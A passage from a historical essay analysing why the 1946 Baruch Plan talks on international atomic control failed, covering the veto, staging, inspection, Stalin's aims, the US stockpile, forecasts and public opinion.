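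In July 1946 Wallace wrote to Truman again, this time attacking the American plan. He argued that other countries would have to disclose their uranium and give up military research while the United States kept its technical knowledge until it was satisfied with the controls. The letter became public in September, during a wider quarrel about policy towards the Soviet Union, and Truman dismissed Wallace a few days later.

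Baruch complained that Wallace had misunderstood the plan. Baruch was partly right, because he had asked for the charter to fix the stages, so the United States would not have decided alone when each one began. But Wallace was right that the other countries would have had to make their main concessions before the United States gave up its bombs.

The Soviet position began to shift in the autumn, at least in public. The historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its "passive defense" was failing because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was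 necessary.

Molotov spoke to the UN General Assembly the next day. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". He proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as the most important task, but did not mention international control.

The Americans attacked this omission, so on 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council. Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate because, unlike atomic inspection, it would be temporary.

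Molotov also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Kihss reported that Gromyko repeated this on 30 December, calling it "indisputable" that inspection bodies should follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union still insisted on its veto over punishments but no longer claimed one over every inspection.

This was a real but limited change from July. Molotov did not accept international ownership or inspectors with unrestricted access, and he still required the ban to come first. According to the Wilson Center account, the cables do not show that Stalin or Molotov wanted an agreement or thought one possible. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control, according to the Department of Energy.

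The General Assembly adopted a resolution on disarmament on 14 December that included most of the wording Molotov wanted. In the Atomic Energy Commission, meanwhile, Baruch was pressing for a decision, and on 5 December he submitted proposals for the commission's first report, which was due by the end of the year. In Gromyko's translation, cabled to Moscow and published by the Wilson Center (1946), Baruch answered the Soviet draft by saying that outlawing atomic weapons was an essential part of any control system, but that a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it.

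Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the text. On 27 December, a working committee approved everything except the veto clauses, which it left to the full commission. Baruch said that only would-be violators wanted a veto, a remark Gromyko later called "light-minded".

The commission met on 30 December. Kihss reports that Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian. He asked the commission to go through Baruch's proposals item by item and to delete the veto clause, but did not ask for a vote on this. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto separately, which would have shown how much the two sides agreed on, but then dropped the idea.

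The commission adopted the report that afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States voted for it. The Polish delegate praised the work but said some passages lacked the necessary agreement of the five great powers.

Baruch's motion called for the report to reach the Security Council by 31 December, and the report bears that date. This may be why some later histories put the vote on the 31st.

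### How the talks ended

Baruch considered his task finished and resigned. On 4 January, Truman (1947) congratulated him in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* for having "secured the acceptance by the Commission of the United States proposal". But the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, had abstained.

The Security Council debated the report early in 1947 and in March sent the problem back to the commission. The Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments, and in June it put forward its own ideas on inspection. Inspectors could visit declared plants at set intervals, but could not be stationed in a country permanently. The majority objected that this would do almost nothing to find secret plants.

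Wu describes a debate from that year that shows how little progress the two sides were making. A Soviet amendment called for destroying all atomic weapons but left out the majority's provision for using their nuclear fuel peacefully. The American delegate replied that controlling this fuel mattered more than dismantling the bombs, since a state that kept the fuel could build new bombs. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction, and in the end the commission could not even agree on what "destruction" meant.

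When the commission adopted its second report in September 1947, the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948, the majority admitted in the third report that the talks were at an impasse and asked to suspend them. That June, Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the Baruch Plan would create an international trust run by American financial and industrial monopolies. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports.

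The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly also insisted that the commission continue its talks. In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, it agreed to suspend the commission's work.

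## Why did the negotiations fail, and could they have succeeded?

People have blamed the failure on Baruch's stand on the veto, the order of the plan's steps, Stalin's determination to have a bomb, weak American support, the growing Cold War and confused policymaking. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were so many obstacles that removing one would not have produced an agreement. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably have failed too.

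They are probably right about the two plans proposed in 1946. It is harder to say whether a different, earlier American offer would also have failed, because the United States never made one.

### The veto

The public quarrel was mostly about the veto, and official histories still emphasize it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto. But it also says the Soviet Union justified its December abstention by arguing that Baruch's plan did not prohibit the bomb, which is an objection to the order of steps.

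Several critics at the time thought the veto Baruch was fighting over didn't matter. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if the control system broke down, so would cooperation in the United Nations, and a veto there would make little difference. Wallace argued that if a country violated a ratified treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, so "the question of veto becomes meaningless". Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant.

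If the veto was irrelevant, it was irrelevant to the Soviet Union too, yet the Soviet Union defended it stubbornly, probably to keep the UN from legitimising an attack. Without the veto, a Security Council majority like the one that backed Baruch in December could have declared the Soviet Union in violation and authorised the use of force against it. Although a veto would not have stopped American bombers, the Soviet Union could have used it to deny them UN approval.

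Baruch wanted punishments that no country could veto, and Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to the president, agreed. When Baruch asked him and several other senior officers for advice in May 1946, Leahy replied that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make people want to comply, and that a majority of the Security Council must be able to impose punishment. Baruch then repeatedly told the American public and politicians that the veto issue was crucial. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this left him little room to compromise.

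Even if Baruch had compromised on the veto, the talks would not have produced a treaty. The Soviet Union would still have wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and the United States would still have refused. The two sides were also far apart on inspection. The dispute over the veto did make the talks more bitter.

### Who goes first?

Wallace had a better criticism of the American plan. In the July 1946 letter he compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards were things the Americans did not know: how far Soviet atomic research had got, and how much uranium and thorium the country had. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards immediately, and would then decide whether to go on playing.

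Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after the survey of raw materials, having given up very little. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* made a similar complaint in its first detailed attack on the plan, asking why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

Baruch wanted the charter to fix the stages, which would have given the other countries some protection. But a charter cannot force a government to carry out the later stages. The Soviet timetable would have put a similar risk on the Americans, who would have had to disarm and then hope for serious inspection.

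Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the Soviet Union loses 30 units of security if it discloses its mines and laboratories first, whatever happens next, because it cannot take the information back. If both sides then complete the deal, it gains 50 units, which more than offsets the loss. Going first is worthwhile only if 50 times the chance of completion is more than 30, so the Soviet government must think completion more than 60 percent likely.

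If the United States disarms first, it loses 50 for certain and gains 60 only if the deal is completed, so it needs the chance of completion to be above 83 percent. Suppose also that the side going second gains from a completed deal and loses nothing by waiting.

| Illustration | Certain loss from going first | Gain if completed | Chance of completion needed | Expected result at 50 percent |
|--|--|--|--|--|
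| Soviet Union discloses first | 30 | 50 | More than 60 percent | −5 |
| United States disarms first | 50 | 60 | More than 83 percent | −20 |

If each government gives the other a 50 percent chance of finishing the deal, both refuse to go first and the talks fail. Yet a completed deal would leave both better off, the Soviet Union by 20 if it disclosed first and the United States by 10 if it disarmed first. The talks can therefore fail even if neither government opposes international control.

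Smaller steps can help. Suppose the Soviet Union discloses half its secrets, then waits for an American step that reliably shows whether the United States intends to finish. The Soviet Union loses 15 for certain and has an even chance of going on to lose another 15 and gain 50. Its expected result rises from −5 to +2.5, so it accepts. Halving the American concession only improves the American expected result from −20 to −7.5, so the United States would need to divide its concession into even smaller steps.

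This remedy needs an American step that a government planning to back out would be unlikely to take. One possibility was to halt bomb production. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012) describes a 1946 memorandum by Baruch's scientific adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, on whether the United States should stop making bombs immediately. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the country had only about seven bombs at the end of that year, so future production mattered more than the existing stock. A halt would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint while letting the United States keep those bombs. It would have been weaker evidence of good intentions than destroying them, since the factories could have restarted.

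Leahy had advised Baruch that no treaty should limit American production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection methods had proved effective in tests. The peace treaty with Japan took effect only in April 1952, more than two years after the first Soviet atomic test.

### When inspection helps an attacker

A fairer timetable would still have required inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspection because inspectors would see too much. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. According to the paper, the usual explanation that states avoid arms control because they fear secret cheating can't be the whole story, since a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors look.

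Their model involves two states, one that may try to arm and another that watches it and can respond with war or its own arms build-up. They could instead agree that the first will stay unarmed in return for concessions. The deal has to meet two requirements.

The first is transparency, which means that monitoring must catch cheating often enough for cheating not to pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

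δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in each period with probability λ. G is the value of success compared with getting caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the cheater expects to lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and it limits the reward the watching state can offer. The cheater loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails and the monitors notice, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ discounts results that arrive one period later. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet.

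Inspections must also leave the inspected state secure. The more inspectors learn, the better the inspecting state may do in a war, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal with inspectors is possible only if some level of openness would deter cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable. If no such level exists, the two states arm or fight even though both would have preferred a deal.

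The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a cheater is no further ahead than it would be without a deal. This seems to conflict with Baruch's view that a short warning time made automatic punishment essential.

But Coe and Vaynman assume that the deal itself does not change the military balance, and the Baruch Plan might have changed it. The Authority might have put one of its production plants in the Soviet Union, which was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor in 1946. If the Soviets had seized that plant, the United States could have been worse off than with no treaty, so Baruch had some reason to worry.

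Zaidi and Dafoe think this trade-off was severe in 1946. The American military wanted to know what the Soviet Union could do, while Soviet leaders saw extensive foreign access as a fundamental risk. Inspectors who located Soviet mines and atomic plants would also have given the American air force a list of targets. American planners badly needed one because they knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing what to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

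Later documents show both governments thinking in these terms. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA estimate that warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. A 1963 paper for the US arms control agency concluded that the main Soviet objection to inspectors was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal additional targets. The 1963 paper is an American reading of Soviet motives, and neither document shows what Stalin thought in 1946. A 1959 Soviet proposal is more direct evidence. It acknowledged that states needed inspection but also that the information could damage their security until disarmament was complete. It suggested increasing inspection as disarmament progressed, which would also have dealt with part of the staging problem, but it led to no agreement.

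One way round the trade-off is to use a neutral monitor that reports only whether each state is complying. The Atomic Development Authority could in principle have been such a monitor. But Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the monitor, and the Soviet government had little reason to trust one created by a body in which the United States had most of the votes. The Soviet scientific adviser Skobel'tsyn wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice.

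Better inspection methods can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either. In the next round the Americans suggested inspecting a single production facility with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Both governments now thought the risk was small, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. An equivalent would have been hard to find in 1946, when even the location of a mine was secret. The difficulty of inspecting without exposing secrets now comes up in discussions of AI treaties, and a commentary in War on the Rocks puts it first among three warnings about verifying them.

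### Did Stalin want an agreement?

Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. According to the historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up with the Americans or compensate in other ways, such as with larger armies. He opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil and saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract American knowledge.

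Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", according to the Wilson Center.

Gromyko's remark is probably the strongest single reason to think the talks were hopeless, but it has weaknesses. He was speaking long afterwards, with hindsight. He also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so we can't infer from his remark what Stalin would have done if he had believed Truman might.

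The crash programme is not conclusive evidence either. A government that hopes for a treaty may still build a bomb in case negotiations fail, and the United States itself kept making bombs throughout the talks.

Stalin's autumn cables to Molotov are better evidence because they date from the time. They show that he was willing to accept some form of control, at least on paper. But he accepted inspection only after American criticism, and the most obvious explanation is that he wanted to remove an embarrassment. Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the Baruch Plan and offer a coherent alternative.

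The Soviet Union also held to its position on the order of steps. In November 1948, when the UN was discussing quotas for atomic production, a draft directive to the Soviet delegation said that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than a year later.

Stalin would almost certainly have refused the Baruch Plan, and probably any plan that put foreign inspectors all over his country before he had a bomb. It is less certain that he would have refused a looser bargain that began with an American concession, since he never received such an offer.

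### How much did the Americans want one?

American support for international control was broad, but many of the officials who backed it wanted it only on terms that carried little risk for the United States. Truman, for example, warned Baruch in a letter that July about throwing away "our gun". Groves had told Congress in January that the only choices were an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. He also expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb, so supremacy seemed a realistic option.

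Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians largely think Baruch's team made no greater effort to reach a deal because it regarded the plan as the most the United States could safely offer. The team also expected the United States to keep its atomic dominance for decades if the Soviet Union refused. Some historians are harsher. Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) suggests that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko find that American officials hoped to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

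Truman's letter accepting Baruch's resignation is consistent with this picture, because it describes the December vote as "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", although such letters are naturally polite. Coe and Vaynman found that, in later years, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for their own country, because they were confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and leave them with the moral high ground. This does not prove that Baruch was doing the same in 1946.

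There is also evidence that the Americans were sincere. The historians Gregg Herken, whose *The Winning Weapon* is Zaidi and Dafoe's main source, and Barton Bernstein both find that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed it could work. Craig and Radchenko think that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. According to a Soviet cable published by the Wilson Center, as late as November 1946 the American ambassador in Moscow told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in controlling atomic energy, and asked to see Stalin.

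American caution was also understandable. Bush had worried about the shrinking American army, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* points to American fears that Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe. A government in that position could sincerely want international control and still insist on disarming last.

The main American alternative came from Stimson, just before he retired as secretary of war in September 1945. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he wrote that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered much less than whether it would by then be a willing partner. He proposed that the United States approach the Soviet government directly and offer to stop making bombs and lock up the ones it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain accepted matching limits.

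Stimson's idea was close to the early American concession that Baruch's plan lacked, but Zaidi and Dafoe consider it poorly thought out because it had no safeguards or punishments. It also confused the cabinet, where some members thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. The lack of safeguards would have made the proposal easier for Stalin to accept but also easier to break, because he could have signed it and continued the secret programme he was already running.

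### Rivalry and confusion

Relations between the two countries worsened throughout the talks, with disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany, Iran and Turkey. In February 1946 newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent home a long telegram arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Truman's decision to cancel wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. In a letter dated 23 July, Wallace warned Truman of a growing feeling among Americans "that another war is coming" (History Matters, 1946).

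All this reduced trust. In the illustration above, this means each government thought the other less likely to complete the deal. This distrust was not decisive by itself, because the spy scandal and Kennan's telegram both came before the consultants finished their report, and the American government still went ahead with a proposal. Historians also disagree about how much the spying mattered to American policy.

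The superpowers later reached agreements while they were still rivals. Coe and Vaynman compare a proposed freeze on missiles and bombers, which failed in 1964, with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which succeeded in 1972. They argue that satellites had meanwhile made it possible to count weapons without sending inspectors. Rivalry alone does not explain the difference, because the two countries were rivals in both years. But these talks set limits on large arsenals, whereas the 1946 plans would have required the United States to hand over its entire arsenal.

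Washington's decisions were also badly confused. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch, whose chosen advisers knew little about atomic matters. Secrecy was so tight that a January 1946 military plan assumed a need for 196 bombs when the country had only a handful. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Bernstein found that American scientists outside government put far more effort in 1946 into the law for controlling atomic energy at home than into analysing the international plans.

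The Americans misread the Soviet side too. Molotov sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October 1946, and the Americans expected at most mild criticism of the Baruch Plan. He attacked it so fiercely in the General Assembly that they had to prepare a reply in a hurry.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-organized policymaking would have saved the talks. Even if the two governments had understood each other perfectly, they would still have disagreed over whether to eliminate the bombs before inspections began, as the Soviet Union wanted, or afterward, as the United States wanted. Confusion probably did the most harm by making the American monopoly look more secure than it was. Groves controlled most of the secret information, and his confident forecasts made an early concession seem unnecessary.

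### What would have had to be different?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider five changes that might have led to international control, and call them distant counterfactuals:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, because the Soviet Union is less expansionist or the United States is more tolerant of its expansion.
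- They are equal in both atomic and conventional forces, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
- Policymakers look much further ahead, or are far more frightened of an arms race.
- The United States halts the Soviet programme by force or the threat of it.

Stalin's death would have been the smallest change to history, but Zubok's suggestion is only a guess about men who had worked under Stalin for years. Greater foresight would have been needed in Moscow as well as Washington, because even if the American government had been frightened, Stalin was not very afraid. A successful attack would have given the United States control by conquest, which is not what the negotiators were discussing.

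The American monopoly on the bomb gave the United States something to offer, but it also made a fair exchange harder to design. Equal powers can give things up at the same time and in the same amounts, so neither has to go first. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that a technological lead will make a treaty possible. But in 1946 equality would have meant a Soviet bomb, and so no American monopoly to trade away.

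The list leaves out a more generous American opening, such as a halt in production or Stimson's direct approach, because Zaidi and Dafoe see American policy as only one of several obstacles. People who put more weight on American choices can reply that Stalin never received such an offer. That is true, so the offer was untested, but his crash programme and his dislike of foreign inspectors are both reasons to expect that he would have taken any concession and kept building.

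The 1946 negotiations alone cannot show whether removing one obstacle would have led to an agreement, because Stalin's ambitions, American caution, the staging problem and the early Cold War were all present at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, but they also warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The two claims are compatible only if the shock would have had to be very large.

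The Baruch Plan's failure shows that a monopoly on the bomb, public alarm and a detailed plan do not guarantee an agreement. A single case cannot show that they are useless, how often they would fail in other circumstances, or which causes of the failure mattered most. Documents from the time can narrow the possibilities, as Stalin's cables do for his views on inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe had far more historical work to draw on for the American side than for the Soviet one. New Soviet documents may reveal more about what Stalin wanted, but they are unlikely to contain his response to an offer to halt American bomb production, because the United States never made one.

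## How long did the American monopoly and the public alarm last, and what leverage did they give?

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for a little over four years, but the serious attempt to exchange that position for international control took less than a year and a half. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the atomic monopoly from the first American test to the first Soviet one, which gives these intervals:

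| From | To | Length |
|--|--|--|
| First American test, 16 July 1945 | First Soviet test, 29 August 1949 | About 49 and a half months |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | First Soviet test | Just under 49 months |
| Hiroshima | Baruch's speech, 14 June 1946 | A little over 10 months |
| Baruch's speech | The commission's vote, 30 December 1946 | Six and a half months |
| The commission's vote | First Soviet test | 32 months |

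The talks had therefore reached deadlock 32 months before the American monopoly ended. The Soviet bomb cannot explain why the chance for international control was lost, although Soviet confidence that a bomb was coming may have contributed.

The Americans took ten months to make their offer. They could have saved some of that time by preparing a plan before Hiroshima, but it is hard to see what they would have gained, since the long debate that followed changed so little.

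### A handful of bombs

The size of the early American stockpile was an official secret until 1993, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The Department of Energy gives these totals:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year |
|--|--|--|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
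| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |

Baruch was negotiating for a country with at most nine bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe's figure of about seven at the end of 1946 is slightly lower than the official one, and even these were probably sets of parts, not assembled weapons. Production then rose quickly, and at least 157 of the 170 bombs in the 1949 stockpile were built in 1948 or 1949. The monopoly was therefore much weaker during the negotiations than in 1949, the year it ended.

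Outsiders could only guess how many bombs the United States had. In January 1947 Chapman Pincher, the weapons expert of the London *Daily Express*, put the number at 96, according to *Atom Bomb Question*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. In a 1949 speech Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the U.S. atomic energy law, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the passage, in which he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

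This secrecy may have helped the United States abroad, since a rival that thought the country had 96 bombs would be more careful than one that knew it had nine.

### How long did the Americans think they had?

Most American forecasters expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Estimate | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|--|--|--|--|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years | 1947–48 |
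| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| US central intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

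The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). War on the Rocks reports that Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" build one.

Bush and Conant's forecast of three or four years was the most accurate. It was slightly too short if counted from September 1944, but its upper end was almost exactly right if counted from Hiroshima, after which Stalin began his crash programme.

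Gordin finds that forecasts of when the monopoly would end were vague throughout the debate. A forecaster who said "five years" might have meant five years until Soviet scientists understood the physics, until a first test or until a useful stockpile. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it a few years later, so the end of the monopoly never seemed to get closer.

Access to secrets tended to make the forecasts worse. Groves knew that an Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. According to Gordin, he was right that ore and heavy industry would be the main obstacles, but he did not allow for Stalin taking industrial plant from occupied Europe and putting the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Oppenheimer, who also knew a great deal, wrote in April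 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", a forecast he called "a bad guess" at a security hearing six years later.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a similar mistake that the CIA's analysts made about uranium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making large amounts of very pure calcium. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody needed so much of it for anything else. The analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

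But prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for a programme of that size. The analysts believed the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly. They had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals. Their forecast became more precise but less accurate over time. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, they repeated for the last time that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

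The Air Force came closest to predicting when the Soviets would have a bomb, but this may not show better judgement. Gordin points out that the Air Force was the service that would deliver atomic bombs, so an early Soviet bomb made it more important. The Navy had the opposite interest and expected a later date.

Baruch gave his speech ten months into the American monopoly. The monopoly lasted four years, so a fifth of it had already passed, but Groves had expected it to last twenty years, and on that estimate only about 4% had passed.

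Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson as secretary of war, agreed with him that exactly when the monopoly would end mattered little. In late September 1945, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported that the best-qualified experts gave the Soviet Union between four and twenty years to build a bomb. Patterson concluded that the monopoly was fairly certain to end within twenty years, and that American policy should aim to prevent an arms race even while the United States was ahead. Few governments plan twenty years ahead, but for one that does, his argument is sound.

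A correct forecast might not have led to a better offer, either. When the Soviet test proved the forecasts wrong, the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. If the American government had known in 1946 that its monopoly would last only three more years, it might also have chosen to build more weapons.

### Was the public alarmed?

American opinion surveys give some idea of how frightened people were, although they cover only one country and their questions differ. The earliest mostly show relief. Gallup (2005) reports that in a poll of 10–15 August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japan and 10 percent disapproved. When Gallup asked adults about the development of the bomb between 24 and 29 August, 69 percent called it "a good thing", 17 percent called it a bad thing, and 14 percent had no opinion. George Gallup explained that the public thought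 the bomb had shortened the war and would later lead to useful energy.

In a later Gallup poll reported by Time magazine, 55 percent of Americans thought developing the bomb had been a good idea, down from 69 percent. But over roughly the same period, support for continuing to make bombs rose from 61 percent in May 1946 to 70 percent.

The 70 percent figure suggests that an early halt in production, the concession that might have tested Soviet intentions, would have been unpopular. It doesn't necessarily mean that those people opposed international control, since Baruch's plan also let the United States make bombs until the controls were working.

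The most detailed evidence comes from a study planned by a committee of the US Social Science Research Council. Researchers surveyed the public in June and August 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. They used ordinary polling and longer interviews, and Eberhart (1947) reported mainly on the interviews.

Ninety-eight percent of respondents had heard of the bomb, and few doubted its power. Interviewers asked how worried people in the country were about it, and then "How about yourself?" Half said they were not at all worried themselves, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

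Most of the half who were not worried still accepted that the bomb was dangerous. They tended to say that they could do nothing about it, that they were busy, or that it was the government's job to worry. One person, who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples, said of the bomb, "Let it come." Only one in seven of those who were not worried said there was no real threat, for instance because the United States would find a defence.

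The people interviewed also overwhelmingly opposed giving the UN control over the bomb. Eberhart found that most of them took this to mean handing the secret to foreign countries, which neither Baruch nor the consultants had proposed. A third of the public could not say even roughly what the UN was for. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how Americans would have judged the actual plan had it been explained to them, but better evidence that the plan had little popular support in the summer of 1946.

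Knowing that the monopoly would end did not seem to change people's minds. Most of those who opposed UN control had just told the interviewer that other countries could make the bomb fairly soon. They reasoned that the world was safe while only the United States had it, because the United States would never start a war. Very few considered how this might look to anyone else. Distrust of the Soviet Union was also widespread.

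The Spectator (1946), a London weekly, thought the alarm was already fading when Baruch spoke. Its 21 June issue said "the first shock of horror of ten months ago" was giving way to an urge to forget. This was one editor's impression, and Eberhart's two surveys were too close together to show a decline since 1945. Most people may never have been very alarmed. Eberhart thought a threatening incident would still have caused a strong reaction, but that for most people the danger was "not on the horizon".

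The alarm that led to the 1946 plans came mainly from scientists and officials. Zaidi and Dafoe give much of the credit to scientists' organisations, whose members used their new prestige to press for control. They could get the government to consider a plan, but a treaty would also have needed the Senate's approval, and senators answered to voters who wanted to keep the bomb. Time described public opinion as "stridently against any real surrender of the U.S. edge in bomb production", and added that nobody thought the country could get enforceable agreements without disclosing what it knew.

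Fear of the bomb did not automatically lead people to support international control. It could also make them want their own country to have the most bombs, and most Americans who thought about it in 1946 seem to have preferred that.

### What could the United States do with its lead?

Some American officials had expected the monopoly to help in diplomacy. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Byrnes argued in the spring of 1945 for building bombs as fast as possible and using them to make the Soviet Union "more manageable". Officials timed the opening of the Potsdam conference, where the Allied leaders met that July, to coincide with the first atomic test. At Potsdam, even Stimson suggested that the United States consider using its monopoly to change the character of the Soviet state, two months before he proposed approaching Moscow with an offer.

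The monopoly gave the United States less leverage than hoped. Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage but did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union. By December 1945 Byrnes had come to support international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this was because he had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

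The bomb was difficult to use as a threat in ordinary diplomacy. Stalin could reasonably doubt that the United States would destroy Moscow over the government of Romania, and he had a large army in central Europe. The bomb was also awkward to trade, because its value fell every year and the two sides probably disagreed about how fast.

Suppose each remaining year of the monopoly is worth the same to both governments. An American official who believes Groves's longest estimate thinks the United States is giving up twenty years of it. A Soviet leader who expects to have a bomb in five years will make concessions worth only five. The official will reject anything the Soviet leader is willing to offer, even if both are sincere. The overconfident American forecasts may have done damage in this way as well as by removing the urgency.

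Soviet leaders talked as if the monopoly would be short. Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's second-in-command, called it "temporary" in October 1947, and Molotov said two weeks later that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin notes that such hints suited the Soviet Union whether or not they were true, because they might discourage the United States from attacking first.

### Ultimatum or preventive war

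Such an attack was the other way to use the monopoly. The United States could have told the Soviet Union to accept international control or face war, or it could have fought a preventive war, attacking without an ultimatum to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

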